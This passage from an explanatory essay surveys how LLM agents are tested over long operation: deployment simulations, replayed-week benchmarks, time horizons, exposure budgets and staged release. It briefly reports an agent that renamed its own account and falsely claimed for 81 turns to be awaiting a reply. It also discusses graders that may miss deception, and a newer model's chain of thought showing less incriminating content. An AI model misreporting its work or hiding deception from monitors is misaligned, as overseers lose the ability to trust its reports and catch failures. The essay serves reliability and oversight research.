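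The rule of three would give a limit about seven times lower, but only for a behaviour that an auditor would recognise from a single case. In a service that sends a billion replies a day, a rate of 0.003 per cent is 30,000 bad replies a day. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

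The sample also includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and other companies' software built on the models. People may well behave differently in conversations they choose to keep private.

Each simulation covers a single reply. In early experiments, the researchers found no clear benefit from simulating more replies, but a single reply cannot show how a user reacts to the new model or how the model then responds. The old conversations also won't contain new uses that a more capable model attracts, or tricks that its users discover will work, as the customers of Andon Labs' shops did. The forecasts held up reasonably well between successive GPT-5 models, which were fairly similar, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would hold up after a sudden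 change in what a model can do.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but any misbehaviour the grader misses will be missing from both. If it misses a subtle kind of deception, the forecast and the field measurement will both show it as rare even if it is common. The grader detects deception partly by reading the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information than its predecessor's.

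## Tests that imitate long operation, and staged release

OpenAI's deployment simulation covers one reply at a time, so it misses failures that take weeks to develop. Developers can look for these failures before most users encounter them by building tests that imitate weeks of work, or by releasing the system to a few users first and watching what happens.

### Replaying weeks of real events

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a test environment that gives agents jobs that last two to nine simulated weeks. It replays real news, Reddit posts, market prices and company filings in their original order. The simulated clock moves only when the agent waits, and a three-week wait takes almost no real time. The replayed data begin in March 2026, after the known end of the models' training data, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on the events in the test.

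Some of the eight tasks are routine, such as sending a daily digest of popular posts for 30 days or reporting three prices every hour for two weeks. Others need judgement, such as warning that a price on a prediction market is about to jump. Jin and colleagues tested eight fairly cheap models and ran each set-up three to six times. They left out stronger models because weeks of simulated work would have cost too much.

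They also varied how the agent woke up. In one set-up, the agent chose how long to sleep. In another, it woke on a fixed schedule and could add extra times. In a third, it wrote a small program to watch for events.

| Task and model | Average score, agent chooses its sleep | Average score, fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Daily digest, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 96% |
| Recording company filings, GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% | 83% |
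| Looking after a brokerage account, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 74% |
| Looking after a brokerage account, Qwen 3.7 Plus | 90% | 72% |

In one run of the digest task, a Claude Haiku agent worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks, and tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. A one-week test would have missed this failure. The fixed schedule mostly prevented such lapses, but it did not always help. On a forecasting task, agents that woke more often kept pushing their predictions towards certainty and did worse.

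Other agents made a poor choice at the start and never reconsidered it. In a task to spot Reddit posts that would become popular, a Qwen agent that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5 out of 100, while runs with six-hour intervals scored 38. Another Qwen agent woke on schedule and did nothing each time. Among the five strongest models on each task, differences between repeated runs of the same set-up were the largest source of variation in the scores, so one good run is weak evidence that the next will also be good.

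The replayed world in *ReLiveGym* does not react to the agent. Its forecasts do not affect prices, and nobody learns how to trick it. The original Vending-Bench has the same gap. Simulating weeks of operation also does not put weeks of wear on the computer the agent runs on, so problems such as a slowly filling disk or an expiring password will appear only if a tester thinks to include them.

### Long tasks and long runs

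In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured how success changes as tasks get longer. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, in 23,392 runs. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to complete them.

| Estimated human time | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
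| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. On a scale that gives partial credit, average scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest groups of software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document tasks. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. The time a task takes a person is therefore only a rough guide to how many chances an agent has to make a mistake.

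Khanal and colleagues argue that errors compound, so that success falls faster than it would if each stretch of work failed independently. They treat a task in the third group as four short tasks in a row. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8 per cent of short tasks, so if failures were independent it would succeed on 0.758⁴, or 33 per cent, of tasks in the third group. It succeeded on 22 per cent. But when the same formula is applied to the published figures for all ten models, eight of them did better than it predicts. The study therefore only weakly supports the claim that errors compound, though it is good evidence that longer tasks fail more often.

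*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that errors persist. It traces 95 failed runs back to their first error, which typically came 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. In an example that the paper takes from another study, an agent was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A test that stops early can easily end after such an error but before its first visible effect. Claude, rather than people, annotated the 95 runs, and it rated its confidence as high for only 38.

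The independent evaluator METR defines a model's time horizon as the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original results, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure.

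A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. METR scores difficulty by how long human testers took, and a model may finish a day of human work in much less time. If an agent checks a price every hour for a year, each check would take a person no more than a minute, but the agent could stop checking at any point during the year.

A 50 per cent success rate is also far below what most operators need. If failures came at a constant rate per hour of human work, a model with a 24-hour horizon would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks of about

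24 × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.35 hours

or 21 minutes. Real failures do not follow such a simple rule, but the example shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises.

Benchmark tasks may also be tidier than ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are a reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast of performance in ordinary work, though they do not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the tasks differ.

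### The exposure budget

Suppose an operator wants to show that an agent has a serious failure less than once in 10,000 hours. By the rule of three, 95 per cent confidence requires

3 × 10,000 = 30,000 hours

without a single such failure. Developers can divide those hours among copies of the agent.

| Copies running at once | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 years |
| 100 | 12.5 days |
| 10,000 | 3 hours |

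One failure during the test raises the required total from 30,000 to about 47,000 hours. The agent must also be much more reliable than the target to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 hours without a failure, and one that is ten times as reliable has a 74 per cent chance.

Agents are much easier to test over long periods of operation than cars, because software is easy to copy. Strigini (2021) cites a RAND calculation that it would take 275 million miles of test driving to show, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate of about one death per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

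The table assumes that every hour carries the same risk, so that the third hour of a run is as informative as the three-hundredth. This is false for faults that build up within a run. Suppose the chance of failure in any hour is one in a million multiplied by the number of hours the agent has already been running. An agent that runs for *T* hours can then expect *T*²/2,000,000 failures, and *N* copies can expect

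*N* × *T*² / 2,000,000

Both of the larger tests in the table use 30,000 agent-hours. Running 10,000 copies for three hours produces 0.045 failures on average, so that test will probably find none. Running 100 copies for 300 hours produces 4.5 on average, with about a 99 per cent chance of at least one. For a fixed total of agent-hours, the expected number of failures grows in proportion to the length of each run. A customer who leaves this agent running for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, has a 39 per cent chance of a failure that the three-hour test would almost certainly have missed.

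Testers can imitate some of the effects of long operation by starting a system in an aged state. They might give a new agent the memory files, unfinished jobs and crowded inbox of one that has worked for months. Similarly, a test with a full directory would have exposed the fault in Spirit's flash memory. This method works only if testers copy whatever builds up during operation. If they don't know what that is, someone has to run the agent for a long time.

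### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer puts a system into limited use, watches it, and extends its use if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much further operation a stage without failures can justify, using driverless vehicles as the main example.

The calculation starts with how confident engineers are, before release, that the system has no fault that could cause a serious failure. Suppose they are 82 per cent confident. Among 100 systems that they were equally confident about, 82 would have no such fault and 18 would have one. Suppose also that each faulty system has an even chance of getting through a given period without failing.

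1. During the first period, nine of the 18 faulty systems fail.
2. That leaves 91 systems with clean records, nine of them faulty.
3. During a second period of the same length, half of those nine fail, which is 4.5 out of 91, or about 5 per cent.

A clean first period therefore gives 95 per cent confidence in a second one of equal length. The even chance is close to the worst case, because systems with a higher failure rate would mostly have failed already, and those with a lower rate would mostly survive the second period too. Bishop and colleagues use the worst case so that engineers do not have to guess the failure rate of a faulty system.

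In general, let *P* be the initial confidence, *s* the chance that a faulty system survives the first period, and *k* the length of the next period as a multiple of the first. The risk of a failure in the next period is

(1 − *P*) *s* (1 − *s*ᵏ) / (*P* + (1 − *P*) *s*)

with *s* set to whatever value makes the result largest. The table gives the amount of further operation that keeps this risk at 5 per cent. The last column is for a fleet that grows at a steady rate from zero, with time measured on the calendar.

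| Initial confidence | Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | Further time for a growing fleet, as a multiple of past time |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 90% | 3 | 1.0 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 |

A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster because more vehicles are running. In one example, five vehicles run safely for two years, which supports another ten years at the same scale. If a factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the allowance lasts only ten months. Adding three a month for the first year extends it to about 15 months. The allowance then grows again, as long as nothing goes wrong.

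Software can spread much faster than vehicles. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent run for 30 days without a serious failure and the initial confidence was 90 per cent. The record supports another 90,000 agent-days. If the developer then releases the agent to a million users who run it continuously, they will reach that total in just over two hours.

Release stages without failures also cannot justify very long operation on their own. To be 95 per cent confident about a hundred times as much operation as they have seen, engineers must start out about 95 per cent confident, so the failure-free record adds almost nothing. This agrees with Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 conclusion, and it means that the confidence must come mainly from evidence available before release.

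That initial confidence is hard to justify for LLM agents. Bishop and colleagues think it plausible that a very simple safety device has no dangerous fault, but not that a complicated system that depends on machine learning has none. For such a system, engineers might instead argue that the failure rate is probably below some small limit. The method then works only until total operation is large enough for even that small rate to matter. It also stops working at the first serious failure, which removes all the confidence built by the clean record. It therefore suits rare, severe failures better than the everyday misbehaviour that OpenAI counts in ChatGPT, which is common enough to measure directly.

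### What an update does to the evidence

The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider this too strict, since small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, they argue that engineers may carry evidence over to a new version if they can show separately that it is probably no worse than the old one.

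The probability that an update makes nothing worse depends on the developer's history, such as how often earlier repairs introduced new faults. Suppose a clean record gives 99 per cent confidence in the next month's operation, and engineers are 95 per cent sure that an update made nothing worse. Their confidence in the updated system is then at least 94 per cent. One update lowers confidence only slightly, but the doubt accumulates. After 12 independent updates of this kind, the chance that none made the system worse is 0.95¹², or 54 per cent.

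Littlewood and Strigini were more cautious about repairs to safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. In their view, engineers can gain confidence in a repair only by running the repaired system for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

Replacing the language model inside an agent is a much larger change than a repair, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. An operator who changes models should probably restart the count of operating hours for any behaviour that depends on the model's judgement. Evidence about the surrounding software, such as whether the scheduler starts jobs on time, is safer to carry over.

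### Objections and replies

Tests built from past incidents can catch repeats, which are a real part of the problem, and they can cover more if their builders vary the details. After the Claude Haiku agent slept too long, for instance, a developer could check for missed work in every scheduled job, whatever the cause. Without such variation, the tests may catch only repeats. Waymo's cars, for example, entered closed freeway lanes again after a repair based on earlier cases. Even varied tests leave out kinds of failure that nobody has seen.

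A more serious objection is that staged release uses the public as test subjects. People who share a road with a driverless car, or receive an email from an agent, have not agreed to help find its faults. A clean record shows only that the harm has not happened yet. Bishop and colleagues reply that limited release lets a developer keep the risk at each stage below a chosen level, and that some faults will appear only in use, however long testing lasts. With staging, fewer people are using the system when a fault first causes a failure, though the fault is still there. That is a good argument for small stages, but it doesn't settle who should choose the acceptable level of risk. A developer eager to expand may set it too high.

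Small stages can also miss faults that depend on scale, as with Waymo during the San Francisco blackout, or on timing, as with Knight Capital's staged installation. Each stage has to last long enough, and include enough of the real conditions, that the failures the developer worries about could occur.

Some failures are too damaging to wait for and learn from, and careful assessment before release does not always prevent them. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly such assessments can go wrong. Developers can sometimes learn from near misses instead, such as the $5 MacBook sales that Andon Labs' approval step stopped.

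Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends matching the controls to the stakes of an action and how easily someone can undo it. Sending money, deleting records and sending messages need stronger checks than drafting a document. Automatic monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm people with alarms. Developers who use a monitor still need long hours of testing. Bishop and colleagues point out that a monitor's effectiveness depends on the system it watches, so one that caught 99 per cent of one agent's errors may catch far fewer of another's.

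Outsiders can learn from these failures only if companies report them. METR lists four sets of rules that cover developers of the most advanced AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice. These rules are aimed at the companies that build the models, so they may not cover a business that only runs an agent on someone else's model.
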